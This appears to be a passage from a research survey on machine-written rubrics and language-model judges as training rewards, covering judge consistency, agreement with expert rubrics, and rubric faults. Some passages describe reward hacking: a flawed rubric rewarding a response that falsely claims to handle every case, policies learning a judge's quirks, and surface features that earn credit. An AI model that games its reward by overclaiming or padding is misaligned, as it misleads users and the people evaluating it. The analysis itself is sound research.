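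Comparing the text of rubrics takes less work than comparing their scores but is less informative. *RubricRM* (2026), which covers image generation and editing, sampled five rubrics per instruction and matched their dimensions by meaning. The average similarity was 0.76 for generation and 0.80 for editing, and the weights differed little. But similar rubrics can give opposite results. One version of the headache rubric has five criteria, including one for the warning about pre-eclampsia. The version without that criterion shares the other four but ranks responses A and B in the opposite order.

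### Five generations and a human revision

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable a rubric generator's output is and how far it differs from a human-revised standard. Their method, *RUBAS*, trains AI agents to use software tools safely. Its rubrics cover the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final reply and its helpfulness. Ordinary code checks every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused a request, so differences in score come almost entirely from the rubrics.

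The test used 200 tasks, of which 50 were benign, 50 sensitive and 100 harmful. For each task a policy made eight attempts, and Loye and colleagues averaged the eight rewards, which run from −1 to 1. They then measured the distance between two versions of the rubrics, $a$ and $b$, by the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i^{a}-s_i^{b}\right|$$

Here $s_i^a$ is the average reward for task $i$ under version $a$, and $N$ is the number of tasks. The error was calculated for each category of task, and the results were weighted by the category's share of the sample. The human standard is a set of GPT-5.1 rubrics that people revised to correct criteria that were ambiguous, too lenient or illogical. For repeatability, GPT-5.1 wrote all the rubrics five times, and the error is the average over the ten possible pairs of runs.

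| Comparison | Benign | Sensitive | Harmful | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and the human revision | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and the human revision | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3.5-397B and the human revision | 0.110 | 0.247 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.1 and itself, rerun | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.120 |

Loye and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 is stable and comes closest to human judgment, but the differences they found are too small to justify ranking the three generators. Rerunning GPT-5.1 changed the scores as much as human revision did. The other two generators were only slightly further from the human standard, even though that standard started out as text written by GPT-5.1. The rubrics reliably separated benign tasks from harmful ones, which averaged about 0.5 and −0.3 respectively in every run.

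Averaging the eight attempts also removes the differences between their scores, which GRPO uses. Suppose one rubric scores three attempts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another scores the same attempts 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Both average 0.5, so the error is zero, but the two rubrics would push the policy in opposite directions. Conversely, shifting every score by the same amount can produce a large error without affecting training. The RUBAS figures therefore don't show how much rewriting a rubric would change what the policy learns.

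### Giving the rubric to another model

A machine-written rubric might be usable mainly by the model that wrote it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria with rating scales for four kinds of text. For two of these, open-ended dialogue (USR) and summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed), other models applied the criteria written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The table gives the range across criteria for each coefficient of agreement between the models.

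| Texts and author of the rubric | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Dialogue, GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| Biomedical, Llama | −0.02 to 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.01 |
| Biomedical, GPT-4o | 0.00 to 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.18 | −0.12 to 0.13 |

On dialogue, the models agreed fairly well about coherence and depth, and less well about humour and creativity. Kappa is mostly lower there because it gives no credit for near misses. On the biomedical summaries there was hardly any agreement, even about relevance and clarity. GPT-4o's criterion on the use of terminology had an intraclass correlation of zero, though one might expect it to be fairly objective.

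A lack of spread in the scores may explain part of this collapse. When GPT-4o applied its own criteria to the biomedical summaries with and without worked examples, it gave the same score 92% of the time, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.53. That pattern is typical when nearly every text gets the same score, because the lack of spread lowers all coefficients of this kind. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini repeated only 41% of its own scores.

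The five models also had trouble judging the same biomedical summaries when they applied human-written criteria. Their scores correlated with human scores at between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue, so the rubrics themselves may not be the main problem either.

All five models date from 2024, so the figures may understate what current judges can do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes that three strong, newer models made on human-written criteria. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. In research reports, GPT-5.4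 was among the more lenient judges. Because these judges are strict about some criteria and lenient about others, changing the judge can change which response scores highest.

### Asking the same judge again

In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a single judge in the most detail and used the results to change training. The team, from the Chinese company Tencent and three universities, used HealthBench, a set of finance and law tasks called PRBench, and a third set from five professional fields. Experts wrote all of these rubrics, so the findings about the judge may not carry over to machine-written criteria.

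The method has the judge check each criterion several times for each response. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge passes a given response on a given criterion. The variance of a single verdict $v$ across a group of responses then splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)\right]$$

The first term is the stable difference between responses, which the policy should learn from. The second is noise, which is largest when $q$ is near one half and the judge's verdicts split about evenly.

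With one verdict per response, we can estimate only the sum of the two terms, the variance between responses and the variance between repeated gradings of the same response. Suppose a judge grades 16 responses, always passing eight and always failing the other eight. The first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. If the judge instead tosses a coin for each response, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. In both cases, a single round of grading gives about eight passes and eight fails, and GRPO would reward the passes in the same way. Five rounds would distinguish the two cases. The first judge would give every response either five passes or none, while the second would give most responses two or three.

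Yin and colleagues use agreement between repeated gradings to filter criteria during training. For each group of 16 responses, they count how many of the five verdicts on each response are passes. They then fit a statistical model that estimates how strongly verdicts on the same response correlate, and calculate how much of the variance in the five-verdict averages comes from stable differences between responses. They drop a criterion for the whole group unless there is at least a 55% probability that this share is one half or more, but they keep criteria when the evidence is too thin to decide and protect the most heavily weighted ones. The standard is lenient, because a correlation of one-sixth between single verdicts is enough to bring the share to one half when five verdicts are averaged.

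On HealthBench, more than 40% of the signals were unstable, even when the judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was set to reason at length. A signal is one criterion applied to one group of responses, and it counts as unstable, roughly, if the judge's five verdicts on a response were split for more than a quarter of the group. Vague criteria in the physicians' rubrics may be partly responsible, but the study didn't separate the effects of unclear wording from those of careless judging.

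Compared with ordinary rubric rewards, filtering raised the average score across five test sets from 30.6 to 33.7 for a small policy, Qwen3-4B, and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a larger one, Qwen3-30B. The ordinary rewards also averaged five verdicts, so voting alone doesn't explain the gain. Dropping the same proportion of criteria at random made the small policy worse than no filtering, so having fewer criteria doesn't explain it either. The gain depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 55% to 70% removed about a quarter of the HealthBench criteria and left the small policy slightly below the unfiltered baseline.

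The same judge model graded both the training responses and the test responses, so a policy could have scored higher by learning that judge's preferences. A blind comparison reduces this concern. Experts preferred the small policy trained with the filter on 72 of 100 health questions and 79 of 100 finance and law questions, and preferred the unfiltered one on 9 and 18, respectively.

Yin and colleagues also report that the filter raised agreement between gpt-oss-120b's training signals and expert labels on PRBench from 72% to 96%. This increase is harder to interpret because, for the filtered version, experts could also mark an item as one to drop, and a matching decision counted as agreement. The filter dropped about 15% of items, while contradictions between pass and fail fell from 28% of items to 2%. Dropping 15% of items cannot explain all of that 26-point fall, so the verdicts or the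 expert labels must also have differed between the two conditions.

Developers can make a judge more consistent by switching to greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most probable next word. In Yin and colleagues' tests, this improved stability but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with extended reasoning. When Gerek and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without reasoning, 4.8% of its verdicts on a given fix and criterion varied across five runs. With moderate reasoning, 6.9% varied, and the average scores of about a quarter of the fixes shifted by more than 0.10. Gerek and colleagues kept reasoning off for repeatability but acknowledged that they had not established which setting was more accurate. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that this choice could be a mistake where expert agreement matters.

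How stable the verdicts are also depends on the model. Yin and colleagues had three recent models grade the same 100 answers four times.

| Judge | Typical variation in an answer's score, in points out of 100 | Same score all four times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1 | 62% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.4 | 40% |

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash would put two answers that are really 10 points apart in the wrong order about one time in ten, and GPT-6 Astra would almost never do so. But many answers in a training group are less than 10 points apart.

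Machine-written criteria can be stable by comparison, at least for code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 applied 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by the smaller Qwen3-32B, five times each. The verdict changed at least once on 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. The paper attributes this stability to its instruction that each criterion be self-contained and cover one thing, and concludes that stronger models write clearer criteria. That is plausible, but with 100 criteria per model, chance could explain much of the gap. The 40% from HealthBench is far higher, but it counts criteria with many split verdicts, whereas these figures count single verdicts that changed. The subject and the judge also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that machines write clearer criteria than physicians.

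### Comparing verdicts with human labels

A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so two benchmarks compare judges' verdicts on each criterion with labels that people assigned or checked. Both use criteria that people wrote or verified.

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench from 2,458 such verdicts on research reports and on the records of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens (units of text, mostly shorter than a word). Two groups of people separately labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81, before settling their differences. RuVerBench scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge correctly identifies, on which guessing gives 50%.

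The best judge for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7% against the final labels, and the best for coding, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. The human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best judges are about as accurate as a single group of trained annotators. Among the weaker judges, the small Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than guessing on research reports, and gpt-oss-120b, the judge in Yin and colleagues' training runs, scored 88.9% on reports and 77.1% on coding.

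These results probably overstate how consistently judges grade with machine-written rubrics. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria because they were subjective, combined several conditions, or could not be checked from the available evidence. Machine-written rubrics may not get this screening before they are used in training.

They also varied the judging procedure on a fifth of the benchmark. A stricter instruction raised gpt-oss-120b's score on coding by 8.5 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, by 9.2. The test used fewer than 200 coding items, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but it shows that the wording of the judge's instructions is itself a source of error. Checking four or five criteria in one call reduced every tested model's accuracy on coding, often by more than ten points, but made little difference on research reports. Taking a majority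 of repeated votes helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and the remaining errors are mostly ones the judge makes every time. Yin and colleagues also found little benefit beyond five votes.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on difficult verdicts about whether answers follow instructions. Four models first checked whole rubrics, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then rechecked the remaining criteria one at a time. Items on which they now agreed formed an Easy set of 2,034. When they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed their reasons, and the items on which those two reached the same verdict formed a Hard set of 1,452. On a sample of 160 items, the resulting labels matched human labels 85% of the time (kappa 0.70).

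GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the Easy set but only 56% on the Hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56% on the Hard set, while GPT-5.1 scored 72% and Gemini 3 Pro 83%. The highest score was 85%, by o3, but o3 helped to decide the correct answers. The low scores aren't representative of ordinary grading, because the Hard set deliberately excludes easy cases. They still matter for training, because the policy learns only from criteria on which responses differ, and these are likely to include many of the borderline cases.

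In a preliminary test, Pan and colleagues also checked how well agreement between models predicts correctness, using 506 items labelled by human annotators. When four different models all agreed, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time, but on disputed items the majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time. Disagreement between different models is therefore a useful sign that a judgement may be wrong, even when no human label is available.

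### Agreement that doesn't depend on the response

Judges can also agree for reasons unrelated to what they are grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion, without the question or the response. The classifiers did better than chance on HealthBench and on ResearchRubrics, a set of expert rubrics for research questions. In some cases they scored above 0.8 on standard measures, even after corrections for the uneven numbers of passes and fails.

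Even if a judge graded every answer correctly, its verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording of the criteria. Most answers meet some criteria and fail others, and a classifier can learn that demands for an exact dose, for example, usually go unmet. The judge may also rely on the wording itself. Bagaria and colleagues found some support for this, since their judge often kept its verdict when they reversed the content of an answer. But that judge was the small Qwen2.5-7B, which reached only 65% even on Pan and colleagues' Easy set, and stronger models may well behave differently.

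Under either explanation, measures of agreement that pool many criteria can mislead. Suppose half the criteria are easy and half are hard, and two judges ignore the responses. Each judge independently passes easy criteria 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, at random. They agree on 82% of verdicts. Since each judge passes half of all items, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is a respectable 0.64. These verdicts are useless for training because they contain no information about which response to the same prompt is better. Balanced accuracy on a pooled benchmark has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues' method avoids it by comparing responses to one prompt on one criterion at a time.

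### What a complete test would need

There are now good measurements of how consistently one judge repeats its verdicts and how accurately strong judges apply clear criteria written by people. Much less is known about how well different current models agree when they apply machine-written criteria, and least is known about what happens when a generator writes the rubric again. Gerek and colleagues separated the effect of rewriting the rubric from that of regrading, but they used one generator and one judge, and the fixes came from many different coding systems. The RUBAS comparison averages across attempts, which hides the differences between them.

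A complete generalizability study would have several generators write several rubrics for each prompt, and several judges apply each rubric repeatedly to a group of answers from a single policy. It would show how often a new rubric changes which answer in a training group scores highest. For now, the developer of the headache rubric can estimate how often a judge would change its verdict on Disprin, but has little basis for estimating how often a newly generated rubric would mention pre-eclampsia.

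## How machine-written rubrics compare with expert ones

A judge can apply a machine-written rubric consistently and still check the wrong things. Researchers test for this by giving the same judge a human-written rubric instead. In the main test of this kind, replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones raised the average accuracy of seven judges on difficult comparisons from 56% to 83%. Later studies suggest that the size of this gap depends on which comparisons researchers choose, and that generators given more information can write rubrics that come much closer to expert ones.

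### Same judge, different rubric

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses with recorded human preferences from existing datasets. The pairs cover chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. For each prompt, two annotators separately wrote criteria without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor the rubric to the answer they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping the criteria on which the two annotators agreed. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

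Each judge chose the better response under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the recorded preference. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between own and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
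| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

For the five stronger judges, writing a rubric first added about 2 to 4 points, and using the human rubric instead added another 22 to 28. Because the judge is the same in both conditions, the gap between them reflects rubric error. With the human rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 9 to 12 points below the other judges, which reflects judge error because they all used the same criteria.

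The generated rubrics did worst on safety. Across several methods of generating them, judges chose correctly on only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. There are only about 80 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The human rubrics include criteria for when a response should refuse. A refusal fails nearly every item in a rubric that lists what a helpful answer would contain.

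Extra computation didn't close the gap between generated and human rubrics. Generating more rubrics can't supply a criterion that all of them omit. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy slipped from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Rounds of self-refinement changed either model's accuracy by a point or less. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

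### What the generated lists contain

Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria to the human ones. The generated rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Coverage was highest for a method that starts from general criteria people had selected. Of the generated criteria, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubric, a share Zhang and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

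That name is too harsh, because an unmatched criterion can still be sensible. Long lists also tend to leave more criteria unmatched. One method produced an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt. If the human rubric has five criteria and each matches one generated criterion, about two-thirds of the generated list will be unmatched. The measured share for that method was 73%. Length can't explain the 54% unmatched share in the shortest lists, which averaged 4.4 criteria.

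A separate rating of individual criteria is a better measure of how many are bad. In that rating, 18% of the generated criteria fell in the lowest category for necessity, compared with 10% of the human ones, and 14% were classed as strict but unnecessary, compared with 8%. Generated rubrics therefore contain more unnecessary criteria than human ones, but far fewer than the hallucination rate suggests. The missing criteria are probably a bigger problem.

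### An impossible request

One RubricBench prompt asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". No realistic program could do this. The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge that, state which queries it supports and which it excludes, and provide code for the supported ones. The generated rubric requires complete coverage. It also requires a particular software library and a particular design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

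Response A is a partial converter that claims to handle every case. Response B explains that full conversion isn't feasible and offers code for a defined subset. B scores higher under the human rubric because it states its scope accurately and its code works, but under the generated rubric B fails for being incomplete and A passes. If these were the only two responses in a GRPO group, A would get an advantage of +1 and B −1, however small the difference in reward, so the policy would learn to make the false claim.

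The judge is partly at fault, since a careful reading of A's code would show that it is incomplete too. If the judge had caught this, both responses would have failed on completeness, and the criteria requiring a library and a design pattern would have decided which scored higher. B would still get no credit for its honesty, because no criterion covers it.

A second case is less clear-cut. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate rather than guess, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates the result loses. That response wins under the generated rubric. Many users would also prefer it, provided it stated its assumption.

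### How far the gap generalizes

RubricBench excludes easy comparisons. A pair of responses qualified if the prompt made several demands, some of them unstated, or if the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Pairs also qualified if AI judges made at least two errors in reasoning about them. This selection explains how two judges without a rubric could score below 50%.

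The gap of 22 to 28 points therefore applies to pairs of this kind. If these pairs made up a tenth of a dataset and both kinds of rubric did equally well on the rest, the overall gap would be less than 3 points. These pairs may still have a disproportionate effect in training, because a policy that learns to write longer and more polished answers will produce more of them.

The human rubrics also took more work. Three people contributed to each one, and Zhang and colleagues spot-checked some against responses from other models, while the generated rubrics came from quick automatic procedures. The experiment therefore compares rubrics that differ in effort as well as authorship, although the refinement results suggest that more drafting alone wouldn't have helped the generated ones.

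Even with the human rubrics, about 15% of choices were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found cases where the judge identified a failed requirement but disregarded it when choosing. In one, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that response B didn't provide it, then chose B for its better explanation. Other errors probably come from pairs on which people would disagree, where there is no stable preference for a rubric to recover.

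*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with a rubric it wrote itself, so using a newer model didn't remove the problem. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

Sun and colleagues also came close to the human rubrics with a different method, which builds a bank of reusable criteria from pairs of better and worse responses, learns a weight for each criterion, and selects six for each new prompt. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% for the model's own rubrics and 83.1% for the human ones. Since a shared bank nearly closed the original gap, that gap may come more from models not knowing which qualities people care about most than from an inability to write criteria for a particular prompt.

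The comparison calls for caution because the training preferences came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the method could still have learned the preferences of that dataset's annotators. The judge also compared the two responses side by side, whereas most rubric rewards score each response separately. On safety, the method scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

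### When a rubric is worse than none

Generated rubrics didn't reduce accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, but Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that such rubrics can. The team tested them on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE collection. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote rubrics and judged with them.

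| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to generic criteria that add noise. But noise alone would only pull accuracy towards 50%, and accuracy fell below that. Either the criteria tended to score the worse response higher, or ties were counted as errors. Ties are likely when a few broad criteria fit both responses equally well.

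Refinement starts with a rubric written with access to eight sample responses. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. It discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a response from the small model Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.

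The reasoning behind this is that a rubric's risk of choosing the wrong response has an upper bound, which falls as the following ratio rises:

$$\Xi=\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights of the criteria, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better response, and $\Sigma$ describes how much their errors vary and correlate. If all the criteria are equally good and equally weighted, going from 4 to 20 multiplies the ratio by 5 when their errors are independent, but by only 1.2 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. This is why Shen and colleagues remove overlapping criteria and adjust the weights for the correlations that remain.

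The bound also assumes that every criterion rewards better answers. The comparison with Llama 3 8B is an easy way to check this, but it can fail when the small model gives the better answer, for example by admitting that a request is impossible.

The gains may not carry over to other tests. When Sun and colleagues reproduced the method on RubricBench with gpt-oss-120b, it scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for that model's ordinary rubrics. They are a competing team, so the result isn't decisive, but it suggests that splitting broad criteria doesn't reliably reveal the criteria people had in mind.

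Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that rubrics below a certain quality do harm. Shen and colleagues' results support this for two older judges but don't show where the threshold lies. The judges in RubricBench gained slightly even from rubrics that missed most of the human criteria.

### Finding criteria and choosing among them

A rubric can lack a criterion because the generator failed to identify it, or identified it but left it out. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) separated these causes in legal due diligence (checking documents before a business deal). They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others. Each test task had 5 to 17 documents and a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria written by senior practitioners.

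GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract provisions or following a company's name from one document to the next. It produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the expert criteria. Karkehabadi and colleagues then ranked the candidates without using the expert rubric, and the top 60 covered only 34.9% of the expert criteria. Choosing 60 candidates with the expert rubric in view covered the full 87.6%, so the lower coverage came from the ranking.

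They conclude that selection is a major bottleneck, but their ranking rule was weak. It favoured candidates that resembled many others, so it tended to pick the same point several times. The ranking covered 40% of the expert criteria available in the pool. Choosing 60 candidates at random from a pool of 400 would cover about 39%, if the pool contained three matches for each of those criteria. Asking a language model to prune the pool made the overall match with the expert rubric worse.

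A single call to GPT-5.6 Sol covered 78% of the expert criteria, averaged over three types of task. This is far above the coverage in RubricBench, but the model is newer and the documents contain many of the facts that the experts ask about. Unless its list was very long, the model chose criteria better while writing than the ranking rule did afterwards. The same model judged which criteria matched, and no person checked its judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

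In both studies, generating more criteria in the same way added little. It raised coverage by at most 1.5 points, while each new way of searching the documents raised it by 6 to 10 points.

### Marking rules that the question doesn't reveal

School marking shows another kind of knowledge that a generator can lack. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) trained small models to assign students' short answers to score levels described in a rubric. For two datasets with human rubrics, they also tried rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the question, any reference answers and up to ten student answers per level.

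One study compared eight model configurations by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each score level equal weight. On ASAP-SAS, an English dataset, generated rubrics changed macro-F1 by between −2.5 and +0.8 points. On ALICE-LP, a German dataset, they lowered it in seven of the eight configurations, and the average change across all eight was −1.6 points. The ALICE-LP test questions were absent from training, so the models had to rely more on the rubric. For ASAP-SAS, the models were trained on marked answers to the same questions and could partly learn the marking standard from those.

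One ALICE-LP question asks students to write scientific questions about the colours and patterns of guppies. The human rubric gives 0 for no scientific question, 1 for one, and 2 for two or more, provided they concern variation between individuals or sexes. The generated rubric instead describes increasing depth of understanding and mentions genetic variation and survival. A student who wrote two simple, testable questions would get full marks under the human rubric but perhaps only the middle score under the generated one.

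This comparison favours the human rubrics, because the correct scores followed the human marking scheme. A teacher might even prefer to reward depth. But a generator meant to reproduce an institution's standard needs a description of that standard.

### Three yardsticks

Some of these studies match criteria, some compare the scores that two rubrics give, and some check whether a rubric leads to the response people prefer. The headache example shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose the expert rubric is the version with the pre-eclampsia criterion, the generated rubric is the version without it, and physicians rank the responses A, B, C.

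| Yardstick | Result for the generated rubric |
|---|---|
| Matching criteria | Covers 4 of 5 expert criteria, with none unmatched |
| Correlated scores | Kendall's tau of 0.33, with scores off by 15 points on average |
| Agreement with preferences | Correct on 2 of 3 pairs |

Matching a machine-written rubric against an expert's can identify missing criteria, and it requires no responses to score. But it gives a vital omission the same weight as a trivial one, and it treats the expert's list as complete.

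Comparing the scores that two rubrics give the same responses shows whether the rubrics' differences matter for those responses. *GenRubric* (2026) compares rankings instead of raw scores because two rubrics may use different ranges, and this also suits GRPO. The result depends on the responses used, so *Rubricon* (2026) includes some from models newer than the one that wrote the rubrics. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates generated rubrics for AI agents that try to reproduce research papers. It first converts the rubrics into checklists, which makes the criteria easier to compare but does not show how well a model would organize a long, nested rubric like those experts wrote for the benchmark PaperBench.

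Agreement with preferences doesn't assume that the expert rubric is right, so it can reveal when a generated rubric is better. However, it doesn't separate the rubric's errors from the judge's, and it depends heavily on which pairs of responses are compared. *RubricRAG* (2026) applies all three measures to HealthBench, but its preference test compares human-written answers with deliberately bad ones, which is much easier than ranking similar answers from one policy. None of the three measures establishes why a rubric gives the score it does. Tests that deliberately alter responses are meant to do this, such as the one in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026).

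### A blind test with analysts

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used all three yardsticks in finance in *FinAutoRubric*, and also asked people to compare the rubrics directly. Their rubrics are machine-written, but with much more help than a prompt provides. Experts write general guidance once. GPT-5.6 Sol then researches each question, with web access and code, and writes criteria that state the correct figures. Claude Opus 5 checks every source and calculation.

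Lee and colleagues scored responses from eight models on three finance benchmarks, using both the generated and the expert rubrics. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.62, 0.51 and 0.68. If there were no ties, this would mean that both rubrics put about 75% to 84% of pairs in the same order. In Gerek and colleagues' test, one model's rewrites of its own rubrics reached a tau of only 0.73 to 0.75, so some of the disagreement with experts may be ordinary variation between any two rubrics. The natural comparison would be the tau between two experts' rubrics for the same question.

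The study also shows that counting matches with expert criteria can be misleading. A simpler method called Qworld covered 68% to 94% of the expert criteria when a match only had to require the same thing, but it had the lowest tau on all three benchmarks. Its criteria seldom stated the expected figure. If a criterion requires a company's debt ratio but doesn't give the correct value, a plausible wrong number will pass. When a match also required the right value, Qworld's coverage fell to between 17% and 24%, compared with 41% to 81% for FinAutoRubric.

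Three analysts then compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric 107 times and the expert rubric 21 times, with 7 ties. Each analyst favoured the generated rubrics by a wide margin, though they disagreed about the exceptions. One common reason was that the generated rubrics gave more weight to the final answer. On the benchmark where scores from the two kinds of rubric agreed least, the analysts preferred the generated ones by 42 to 2, partly because the expert rubrics required facts that the questions didn't call for. Low agreement with an expert rubric can therefore result from flaws in the expert rubric, and three of the 45 expert rubrics contained a factual error.

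The analysts worked in-house for the team that built the system, so they may share its idea of a good rubric. They could also see that one rubric in each pair used fractional points, though not which source it came from. They judged the rubrics by reading them, but a rubric that reads well can still rank responses badly. A small test on ten other finance tasks addresses this last concern, using responses that experts had already graded. FinAutoRubric's rubrics put 22 of 26 pairs of responses in the same order as the experts, and rubrics from a single prompt did so for 16 of 27.

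Rubrics of this quality take a lot of computation to produce. The system allows up to 110 minutes of model work per question, and training needs thousands of rubrics. Most rubrics used in training are written with methods much closer to a single prompt, which did worst in Shen and colleagues' tests.

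## Experiments that alter a rubric or an answer on purpose

A machine-written rubric can rank existing answers well and still reward the wrong thing. For example, the criterion about fetal harm seemed to measure whether an answer warned about other symptoms, because thorough answers included both. One way to expose this is to add a sentence about fetal harm to an answer and change nothing else. The score rises even though the answer still doesn't warn the patient about blurred vision.

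In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics had an average of 3.66 kinds of fault when a judge using them disagreed with human preferences, and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation is weak (0.16), and a difficult prompt could cause both the faults and the disagreement. Researchers can test whether a fault itself causes disagreement by damaging a sound rubric in one known way.

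### Nine faults

RIFT, short for "rubric failure mode taxonomy", was developed from three experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by machines. It originally listed eight faults, which Aich and colleagues revised into nine in a later study. The examples below apply these faults to the headache rubric.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The verdict depends on a term with no objective anchor | "Handles the question appropriately" |
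| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without a reference value or source | "States the correct week for stopping ibuprofen" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion contains several requirements | "Names paracetamol and gives a safe dose" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt calls for | Nothing on the warning symptoms |
| Rigid | The criterion is narrower than the task | "Uses the word 'contraindicated'" |
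| Redundant criteria | Two criteria check the same thing | "Advises against ibuprofen" and "Tells her not to take ibuprofen" |
| Hackability | A surface feature earns the credit | "Mentions the fetus at least twice" |
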